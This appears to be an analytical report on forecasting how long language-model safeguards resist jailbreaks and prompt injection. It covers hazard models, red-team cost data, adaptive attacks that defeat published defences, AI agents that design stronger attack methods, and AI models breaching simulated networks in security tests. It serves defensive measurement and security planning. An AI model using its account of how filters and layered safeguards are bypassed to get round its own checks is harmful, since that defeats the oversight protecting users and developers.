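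Even results reported in hours cannot always be compared. The crowd in Anthropic's first test spent about 670 times as long as the institute's 7-hour search and found no universal jailbreak. The systems, the questions and the required level of detail were all different, so this ratio doesn't measure the two groups' relative efficiency. Tests also define a break differently. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of requests in a domain, Anthropic required answers to all ten or all eight questions, and Talokar and colleagues count a single completed task.

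The effort in Anthropic's public demonstration can be measured in hours, chats or prize money. The 339 participants spent 3,700 hours on 300,000 chats, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, which works out at about 80 chats and $15 per hour of attacks. But only four participants won a prize, so hiring people with the same skills to attack the system could cost far more per hour.

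## Estimating resistance time from test results

Forecasting how long a system will resist requires estimating how often attackers succeed per unit of effort and how much effort they will spend each week. Reliability engineers similarly estimate the chance that a machine or program will run for a given time without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed treating security breaches the same way, with the attacker's effort in place of running time. Running time suits software failures because a program in use can meet an input that makes it fail at any moment, but even a weak system may go years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

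Effort is also a useful measure where time means little. Offering an employee a bribe takes only a moment, and the chance of success depends on its size. Littlewood and colleagues model only breaches per unit of effort. An owner who wants a forecast in weeks also needs a model of how much effort attackers will spend, which depends on who wants to break the system and why.

### Survival and hazard

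Let E be the effort an attacker spends before the first break. The survival function R(e) is the probability that E is greater than e. The hazard rate is the chance of a break per unit of effort, given that none has happened yet. If R falls from 80% to 76% during the 101st hour, the hazard in that hour is 4/80, or 5%.

The simplest model has a constant hazard λ. Then

R(e) = exp(−λe),

and the average effort to the first break is 1/λ. With a hazard of 0.001 per hour the average is 1,000 hours, but individual results vary widely. One search in ten succeeds within 105 hours, and more than a third take longer than 1,000.

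Many tests end before any break, and leaving out these censored results makes a system look weaker than it is. Suppose five testers attack a system separately. Two succeed, after 10 and 30 hours, and the other three give up after 20, 40 and 40 hours. Together they worked for 140 hours and found two breaks, so if the hazard is constant, the best estimate is one break per 70 hours. Averaging only the two successful times would give 20 hours.

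The Kaplan–Meier estimate doesn't assume a constant hazard. At each break, it multiplies the current survival estimate by the share of active testers who did not succeed at that point. After 10 hours the estimate is 4/5. At 30 hours one of the three testers still working succeeds, so the estimate falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. The method assumes that testers stop for reasons unrelated to their chance of success. If they stop because they have run out of ideas, the estimate is too low.

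*The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study how long software projects take to fix publicly known vulnerabilities, and found a median of 34 days. The true median is probably longer, because the study included only vulnerabilities fixed within a year.

Researchers can compare hazard rates between conditions without knowing the rates themselves. Talokar and colleagues assumed that switching the language of an attack multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor, and estimated that factor relative to English. For Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, so each strategy was less likely to work than in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08, so each strategy was more likely to work.

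### No breaks in 3,000 hours

Suppose testers attack a chatbot for 3,000 hours and find no break. If the hazard is constant, the probability of this result is exp(−3,000λ). It equals 5% when

λ = ln(20)/3,000 ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.001 per hour.

If the hazard were above 0.001 per hour, a test this long would end without a break less than 5% of the time, so 0.001 per hour is the 95% upper limit on the hazard.

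Suppose 100 attackers, each as skilled as the testers, work 10 hours a week, or 1,000 hours in total. The data cannot rule out an average of one break a week, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. These attackers put in 52,000 hours a year, so to rule out more than one break a year, the testers would have to work for about 156,000 hours without finding one, which is 52 times as long as the test in this example.

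An upper limit is not a best guess. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, a forecast also requires a belief about λ itself, since nobody knows its value. If every value of λ seemed equally likely before the test, then after T hours without a break the chance of surviving e more hours is

T/(T + e).

By this estimate, the chatbot has a 75% chance of resisting attacks for the first week, a 50% chance for three weeks and about a 5% chance for a year. Someone who already had good reason to think the system was strong would get higher figures from the same test.

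### When the hazard changes

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the hazard may fall because attackers try their most promising ideas first, or rise because they learn from failure. For example, an attacker who guesses at random among 1,000 passwords, without repeating any, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on the first guess and a 1 in 100 chance after 900 failures.

These effects might roughly cancel. The hazard could also look constant to an owner who faces a long succession of attackers, if each gives up early and the next starts afresh. But survival may level off above zero, which would mean that some attackers never succeed, however many resources they use. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern for one automated attack on language models, in which the risk rose over the first steps and then stopped rising despite further computation. A constant-hazard model fitted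 to the early steps would wrongly predict eventual success on every request.

Experiments on the question began in the 1990s. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, planned a pilot in which 10 to 15 final-year computing students, who already had ordinary accounts on a network of 22 workstations, would attack it while other people used it normally. The students were to report what they did and why, because the researchers wanted to combine time, money, skill and experience into one measure of effort.

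*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used intrusion experiments to suggest that attackers go through three phases. In the first, they are still learning and rarely succeed. In the second, the standard phase, they use known methods and succeed much more often. In the third, they have run out of known methods and have to invent new ones, so success becomes rare again. The times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, which is consistent with a constant hazard.

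This supports the simple model only for the middle phase. If 300 beginners test a chatbot for 10 hours each, most of their 3,000 hours may go on learning, and the result will be a poor guide to what they could do later. Ten experts who have used up all the known methods spend their remaining hours inventing new ones, and the experiments give no constant rate for that.

Anthropic's public demonstration also fits a rising hazard, since all four successful participants finished in the last two of its seven days. With a constant hazard and equal effort each day, the chance that all four would finish that late is (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. But the participants had to get through eight questions, so one would expect some delay even if they had learned nothing.

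### Unequal attackers and unequal targets

When attackers differ in skill, the best one may determine the resistance time. Suppose 99 of the 100 attackers would each need 10,000 hours on average to break the system, and one expert would need 10. If everyone works 10 hours a week, the expert finds a break about once a week and the other 99 together find one about every ten weeks, for a total of about 1.1 breaks a week.

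Now suppose the developer hires ten of these people at random to test the system for 300 hours each. There is a 90% chance that the expert is not among them, in which case the ten have a 74% chance of finding nothing in their 3,000 hours. So about 67% of such tests end without a break, and the calculation above then gives an upper limit of one break a week. That is below the true rate, even though the limit should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

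If all 100 people tested the system for 30 hours each, the expert alone would have a 95% chance of breaking it. The total is still 3,000 hours, so the number of testers matters as well as the hours they work.

The targets also differ, because some harmful requests are much easier to get answered than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model an attacker who repeats a randomised attack up to N times on each request. Each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken is roughly

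c · N^(−α),

where c and α depend on the distribution. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success on any one attempt.

In the simplest case, each request has a fixed chance of being broken per attempt, and every chance between 0 and 1 is equally common. The share of requests unbroken after N attempts is then 1/(N + 1). The hazard for the remaining requests falls from 1/2 on the first attempt to 1/101 on the hundredth because the easy requests drop out, not because any request becomes harder.

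Forecasts depend heavily on whether the hazard is assumed to be constant. Suppose half the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts each and α is 0.4. Feng and colleagues' formula predicts that 0.5 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or 20%, will be unbroken after 1,000. A constant hazard would predict 0.5^10, or 0.1%. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points.

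Attacks also improve at different rates with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes the text did worse than another method on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore mislead a developer who expects persistent attackers.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) gives a reason not to extend such curves too far. It finds that attack success on medium-sized open-weight models does not follow a fixed power law, and that the hardest prompts in the test set determine the end of the curve. This must happen with any finite set, because once only the hardest prompt remains, the hazard is constant and depends only on the attack's chance of success on that prompt. The study used 400 prompts, so the end of the curve may describe those prompts more than the model.

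### Shared techniques and layered defences

The models so far treat attackers as independent, but one person's jailbreak may work for everyone. The 100 equally skilled attackers with a hazard of 0.001 per hour find their first break after one week on average. If they keep their discoveries secret, half of them will have a jailbreak after about 69 weeks. If the first to succeed posts the jailbreak online, they could all have it in the second week.

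A test also provides less evidence when testers share techniques. If 100 testers each spend 30 hours trying the same techniques in the same order, they produce 30 hours of evidence instead of 3,000, and the upper limit rises from 0.001 to 0.1 per hour. Real testers fall somewhere in between. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues asked whether attackers all choose from the same small set of ideas, but they had no data to answer the question.

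A system with several layers of defence can also catch attackers before they finish. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for this. Each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability p, and a layer stays broken for an attacker who has broken it. Each failed attempt goes unnoticed with probability u. If the defender notices an attacker, that campaign ends and the defender repairs every layer. An attacker needs (1 − p)/p failed attempts per layer on average, so Lohn puts the chance that at least one of N attackers gets through n layers unnoticed at

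1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^N.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. The formula gives a less than 5% chance that any attacker gets through.

That is far too low, because the formula gives every attacker average luck. An attacker who makes exactly 19 failed attempts on a layer, the average number, goes unnoticed with probability 0.95^19, or 38%. But some attackers break the layer on the first or second attempt and run almost no risk. Averaging over all the possible numbers of attempts gives

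p/(1 − (1 − p)u) = 0.05/0.0975 = 51%.

Over 15 layers, this small difference grows about a hundredfold. Each attacker has a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through, so with 100,000 attackers the chance that at least one gets through is about 99%.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Adding a layer roughly halves each attacker's chance of success, so 22 layers would bring the total risk back below 5%. A modest number of extra layers could offset a very large increase in attackers.

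The layers have to be independent, though. A chatbot might have refusal training, a classifier for prompts and another for answers, but a request disguised as an innocent one could get past all three. Against that technique, the three defences amount to a single layer, and some of the 100,000 attackers would certainly get through. Lohn also leaves out sharing between attackers, arguing that they would fear alerting the defender. That fear may not deter people who post jailbreaks for fun or status.

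### From small tests to rare failures

A test with no breaks puts only a weak limit on the attack success rate, partly because it records only success or failure. If 100 different prompts each fail once, the 95% upper limit is 3%, which would allow 3,000 successes among 100,000 such prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the failures by measuring how close each came to succeeding.

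Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. They can estimate it by running the same prompt many times, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model's probabilities for each word. To predict the highest value in a much larger set of prompts, they take these steps:

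1. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. They take the ten prompts with the highest scores and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
3. They fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts a straight line here under fairly general conditions. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of e^−16, about one in nine million, and the worst of 1,000 has e^−8, about one in 3,000. The exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the method predicts e^−4, or 1.8%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and e^−2, or 14%, for the worst of 100,000.

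The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Results from 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability of obtaining the instructions with any one prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of this size was small in absolute terms. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

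Most of these results concern the probability that a model produces one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a key word, such as the name of an ingredient. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted when the most effective prompt would succeed more than half the time.

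The method works only if future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. All the prompts for a substance came from one AI model following one instruction, so the forecast covers only further prompts generated that way. An attacker who studies the refusals and changes approach draws prompts from a different source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but did not test such a change. Their method can therefore forecast the results of many people trying ordinary attacks, but it cannot predict when someone will invent a new one.

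### From a jailbreak to expected harm

Even a good estimate of resistance time doesn't show how much harm a break would cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects resistance time to harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

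Red-teamers first measure how much time they need to get a given number of harmful requests answered. The model adds this time to the attacker's project. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would make 5 requests a day for 20 days. If it takes 60 days of jailbreaking to get those 100 answers, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after 80 days, and fewer people will persist that long. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success. The safety case counts only the increase over a world without the assistant. (The published formula for that world contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which must be a slip.)

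Clymer and colleagues then simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak appears:

1. The program starts attempts at random dates, and the attackers make slow progress because of the safeguards.
2. On a chosen date, the jailbreak removes all the safeguards. Attackers keep the progress they have made and continue at the unguarded speed.
3. The program records how often attempts succeed from then on, multiplies by the damage, and averages over many runs.

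In the example, the risk exceeds the threshold three months after the jailbreak. The developer's policy is to correct the problem within one month of noticing it, so there is time to spare. The table shows where the inputs come from.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get requests past the safeguards | Measured by red-teamers, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Measured separately, with expert adjustments for illegal methods |
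| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and requests per day | Expert estimates based on capability tests |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert estimate |
| Number of attempts a year, and how long people persist | Expert estimates |
| Damage from a success | Expert estimate |
| Date of the jailbreak | Chosen for the simulation |

The last row matters most for resistance time, because the simulation takes the date of the break as given. It estimates how long the developer has after a jailbreak appears, not how long the safeguards will hold before one does. Even the three months depend on guesses, and the warning time will shrink if people carry out their projects twice as fast as the experts assumed. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems doubtful if the news is public. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain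 parameters, and say the argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

The simulation would be more useful if developers could replace some of the guesses with data, but large-scale attacks of this kind are so rare that they have little to measure.

### Testers are not a sample of attackers

All these calculations rely on testers who were not sampled from the population of attackers. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote by sampling its voters, but nobody has a list of the people who will attack a chatbot, and those people have reasons to hide. The 95% in the zero-break calculation accounts only for chance in the results of attackers who resemble the testers. More hours from the same testers would not make it cover other kinds of attackers.

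In the early intrusion experiments, Olovsson and colleagues chose students with similar skills so that differences in expertise would not complicate the measure of effort, and picked keen computer users to get enough breaches to study. Both choices made sense for a pilot, but they removed the variation in skill that a forecast for real attackers would need.

Clymer and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using testers who are better than the attackers. In their safety case, they claim that red-teamers are on average more competent than novices, and have similar resources and strong incentives. If so, the time a red-teamer needs is a cautious estimate for a typical novice. But the time to the first break depends on the best or luckiest attacker, and a large population can include someone better than every tester. That person could be a hobbyist who means no harm but publishes a jailbreak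 that a novice then uses. Clymer and colleagues recognise this, and want red-teamers to keep working after release and to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks.

A developer could also correct for the difference in skill if its size were known. If real attackers achieve ten times as much per hour as the testers, the upper limit in the central example rises from one break a week to ten. Nobody has measured this factor for any deployed chatbot. Littlewood and colleagues suggested collecting data on attacks against systems in use, though they expected this to be difficult. Such data would come from real attackers, but an owner sees only the breaches that someone detects or reports, and the most skilled attackers are probably the best at avoiding detection and reporting.

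## How better attackers and repairs change the estimate

The estimates in the previous section treat the system and its attackers as fixed, but attackers get better tools and developers repair weaknesses, so the hazard rate also changes with calendar time. A system with a 1% chance of being broken in the coming week has a 59% chance of lasting a year if the hazard stays constant. If attackers improve so fast that the hazard doubles every 13 weeks, the chance of lasting a year falls to 6%. If repairs halve the hazard every 13 weeks, that chance rises to 84%, and the system has an 83% chance of never being broken.

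### Old defences, stronger attacks

Many published defences for language models looked strong because their designers tested them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 of them with adaptive attacks. Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document or web page for the model to read. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The table gives four examples.

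| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 1% | over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key | near 0% | 100% |

A filter called PIGuard held up best, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time. Knowledge of the defence made a clear difference in one case, against MELON, which runs the model a second time to catch hidden instructions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information.

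Human attackers did better than automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The defences had not changed, so the hazard had been high all along and the first tests had missed it. The re-test doesn't show how long a break takes, because it assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and did not measure effort. The success rates also come from different sets of tasks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

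### Attack methods written by AI agents

Attackers can also get more out of the same amount of computation. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received a library of more than 30 published attack methods and instructions to invent better ones. They wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, looked at the result and tried again, with little human involvement.

One target was OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best published method got 19 of 40 dangerous requests past it, or 47.5%. The agents' best method got 32 past, or 80%, and an independent second run of the experiment reached 75%. If every request had the same constant hazard, the rise to 80% on the same budget would mean that the hazard per unit of computation was about 2.5 times as high.

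The other target was the larger version of Meta SecAlign. The agents developed their methods on unrelated models, using a task that had nothing to do with prompt injection. The best of these methods still succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after careful tuning. Nasr and colleagues used a different test, so their 96% and these figures don't form a trend.

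The agents mostly combined parts of known methods and adjusted their settings, and did much worse without the library. *Claudini* therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. It also notes that the methods need access to the target's weights, so they can be used directly only on models that anyone can download.

### A new kind of attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them. The AI is the attacker in these tests, so they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, but one of them shows how a forecast of resistance can fail. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has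 stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a route for an attacker to find.

The design also went through threat modelling and a security review, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In such a review, experts search for ways in, and they would presumably have closed any complete route they found. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" than it did.

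EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success per attempt is 22%. The corresponding lower limit for GPT-6.2 Astra is 78%. Even an accurate estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would therefore not have predicted how often its successors broke in.

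The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that breaking into a real company with the public version would be harder, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

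The same problem applies to a failed search by human experts. If they attack a system for 3,000 hours without breaking it, the constant-hazard calculation gives an upper limit of 0.001 breaks per hour. If a new AI attacker then needs six hours on average to break it, its hazard is about 0.17 per hour, or 170 times the limit. Both figures can be correct, because the limit applies only to attackers who resemble the experts. Unlike the experts, the AI attacker can also run as a hundred copies at once.

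### Costs in dollars go out of date

A dollar estimate becomes outdated even if nobody invents a better attack, because the same AI work keeps getting cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that AI is reducing attackers' costs, partly through "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Suppose the price of a given amount of AI work falls tenfold a year and an attacker spends $1,000 a month. A search that costs $12,000 at today's prices would take 12 months if prices stayed constant, but just over six months if they fell steadily. A search that costs $120,000 today would take ten years at constant prices, but less than 17 months at falling prices. With prices falling this fast, making the system ten times as expensive to break would therefore gain the defender only about ten months.

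The costs on FAR.AI's leaderboard are for queries to the model under attack, and that model's developer may not lower its prices. But an attacker who uses another AI model to plan the attack will pay less for the planning as prices for such models fall. Testers can record the number of queries and the amount of computation as well as the dollar cost, so that others can update the estimate when prices change.

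### When repairs catch up

Developers can also reduce the hazard, by finding weaknesses and repairing them, as NIST advises. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this is enough. Their model runs in rounds. In each round there is a set of attacks that someone could try, and the defence stops some of them. The rest are the uncovered set. With a fixed, finite number of possible attacks, the uncovered set is certain to become empty eventually if three conditions hold:

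- In every round, testing has at least some minimum chance ε of finding each uncovered attack.
- The developer repairs every weakness that testing finds, and the repair works.
- Later updates don't undo earlier repairs.

If there are N attacks at the start, the chance that any remain uncovered after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)^t.

With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 1%, this probability falls below 5% after 986 rounds, or 2.7 years if a round takes a day. The paper also gives a simpler upper limit on the average time, N/ε, but it is very loose. Here it is 100,000 rounds, while adding up the probabilities from the first formula gives an average of about 790.

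Repairs cover all the attacks much faster if each one stops a whole family of related attacks. Suppose each round tries one of the 1,000 attacks at random. If a repair stops only that attack, covering all of them takes 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks form 100 families of ten and each repair stops a whole family, the average falls to 519 rounds. Blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak is the slow kind of repair, because a paraphrase may still work.

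Repairs may never catch up if new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because the developer lets the model read longer documents or use more tools. Suppose ten new attacks become possible each week, and testing has a 5% chance per week of finding each unrepaired attack. The developer eventually repairs every attack, after 20 weeks on average, but about 200 still work at any time, and an attacker needs only one.

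If testing tails off too quickly, the developer may also never find a particular attack. If the chance of finding it is 1/2 in the first month, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the developer is certain to find it eventually. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the developer never finds it. Majumdar and Chavan prove that eventual repair is certain if the monthly chances add up to infinity, as they do in the first case but not in the second.

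The third condition is probably the hardest to meet for language models, since further training can weaken earlier safeguards. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, and each week testing finds 5% of the uncovered ones while updates reopen 0.5% of the covered ones. The number of uncovered attacks then settles at about 91. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of past attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless prompts that it must let through.

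### The defender moves first

The second half of their paper asks how much a defender should spend. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. The defender moves first by choosing two rates, m for finding a weakness before anyone exploits it and μ for repairing it after a break. The attacker then chooses how much effort to spend on the search. With effort a and a discovery rate of r per unit of effort, the attacker wins the race with probability

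ra/(ra + m),

and can then use the weakness for an average time of 1/μ.

If the attacker gains v per unit of time and pays c per unit of effort, attacking is not worthwhile when

mμ ≥ vr/c.

In the paper's main example, m, μ, r and c are all 1 and v is 4. The product mμ is 1, below the threshold of 4, so the attacker puts in one unit of effort and succeeds half the time. Doubling the rates of both finding and repair would deter the attack. But if the cost of attacking falls to a tenth, the threshold rises to 40. The attacker then succeeds 84% of the time at the original rates, and the defender would have to make both finding and repair 6.3 times as fast to deter the attack.

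When deterrence costs more than the damage it would prevent, the defender does best to accept some breaks. In one simulation with very cheap attacks, the defender's best plan was to spend all the extra money on faster repair. The attacker then had control for an average of 0.30 units of time, compared with 0.79 when the defender could spend only on finding weaknesses.

The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for a real AI system. The model assumes that the attacker's gain grows with the time the weakness stays open. This assumption fits an attacker who spies on a company or runs a fraud. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one successful session, and repairing the weakness afterwards doesn't take the instructions back.

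Recent figures for ordinary software show that attacks and repairs are both speeding up. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large vendors were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update by November 2026, and that the developers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand in a month. An NCSC official had argued in September that AI would still favour attackers, because defenders can't use it as freely. At that time there had been no rise in attacks to match the record number of repairs, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of them used new kinds of weakness, so many of the victims could probably have protected themselves with ordinary precautions.

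### Hosted models and open weights

A repair helps only if it reaches the copy the attacker is using. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can change its safeguards for every user at once. OpenAI did this several times after the institute's experts broke GPT-5.5. The developer can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. The hazard can therefore fall after a break, and a jailbreak someone paid for may stop working.

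With open weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. Anyone with a copy can keep using a jailbreak that works on it, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In the Stackelberg model, the repair rate μ for that copy is zero, so no amount of testing can bring mμ up to the threshold. A public jailbreak permanently ends the release's resistance time, so the developer has to find the weaknesses before publishing the weights.

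A company can also run an open-weight model inside its own service, for example as a filter in front of a chatbot. It can then replace the filter when someone finds a weakness, as it could with a closed model. But attackers can practise on their own copy, without query limits or monitoring, and send the finished attack to the company once. Methods like those in Claudini are most useful in this situation.

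### What an estimate should state

An estimate of resistance time should come with the test date, an expiry date, and a description of the attacker and their budget. The description should cover what the attacker knew about the defence, whether they could adapt to it, whether they had the model's weights, and which AI models helped them. The budget should be in hours, queries and computation, with any dollar figure tied to the prices of a particular month.

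For example, a developer might write that ten experts attacked a named version of its chatbot for 3,000 hours in September and October 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. It would add that the experts used the public interface, had full knowledge of the safeguards, and had help from a named AI model. The estimate would expire at the end of January 2027, or earlier if the developer changed the safeguards or a much stronger AI model came out.

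The expiry date is partly a matter of judgement, but falling prices give a rough guide. If AI work gets ten times cheaper each year, its cost halves and a limit in dollars is out by a factor of two after 3.6 months. A stronger model can make an estimate obsolete much sooner. Under the rule in the example, any estimate for Zero Energy based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have expired on the day GPT-6 Astra became available.
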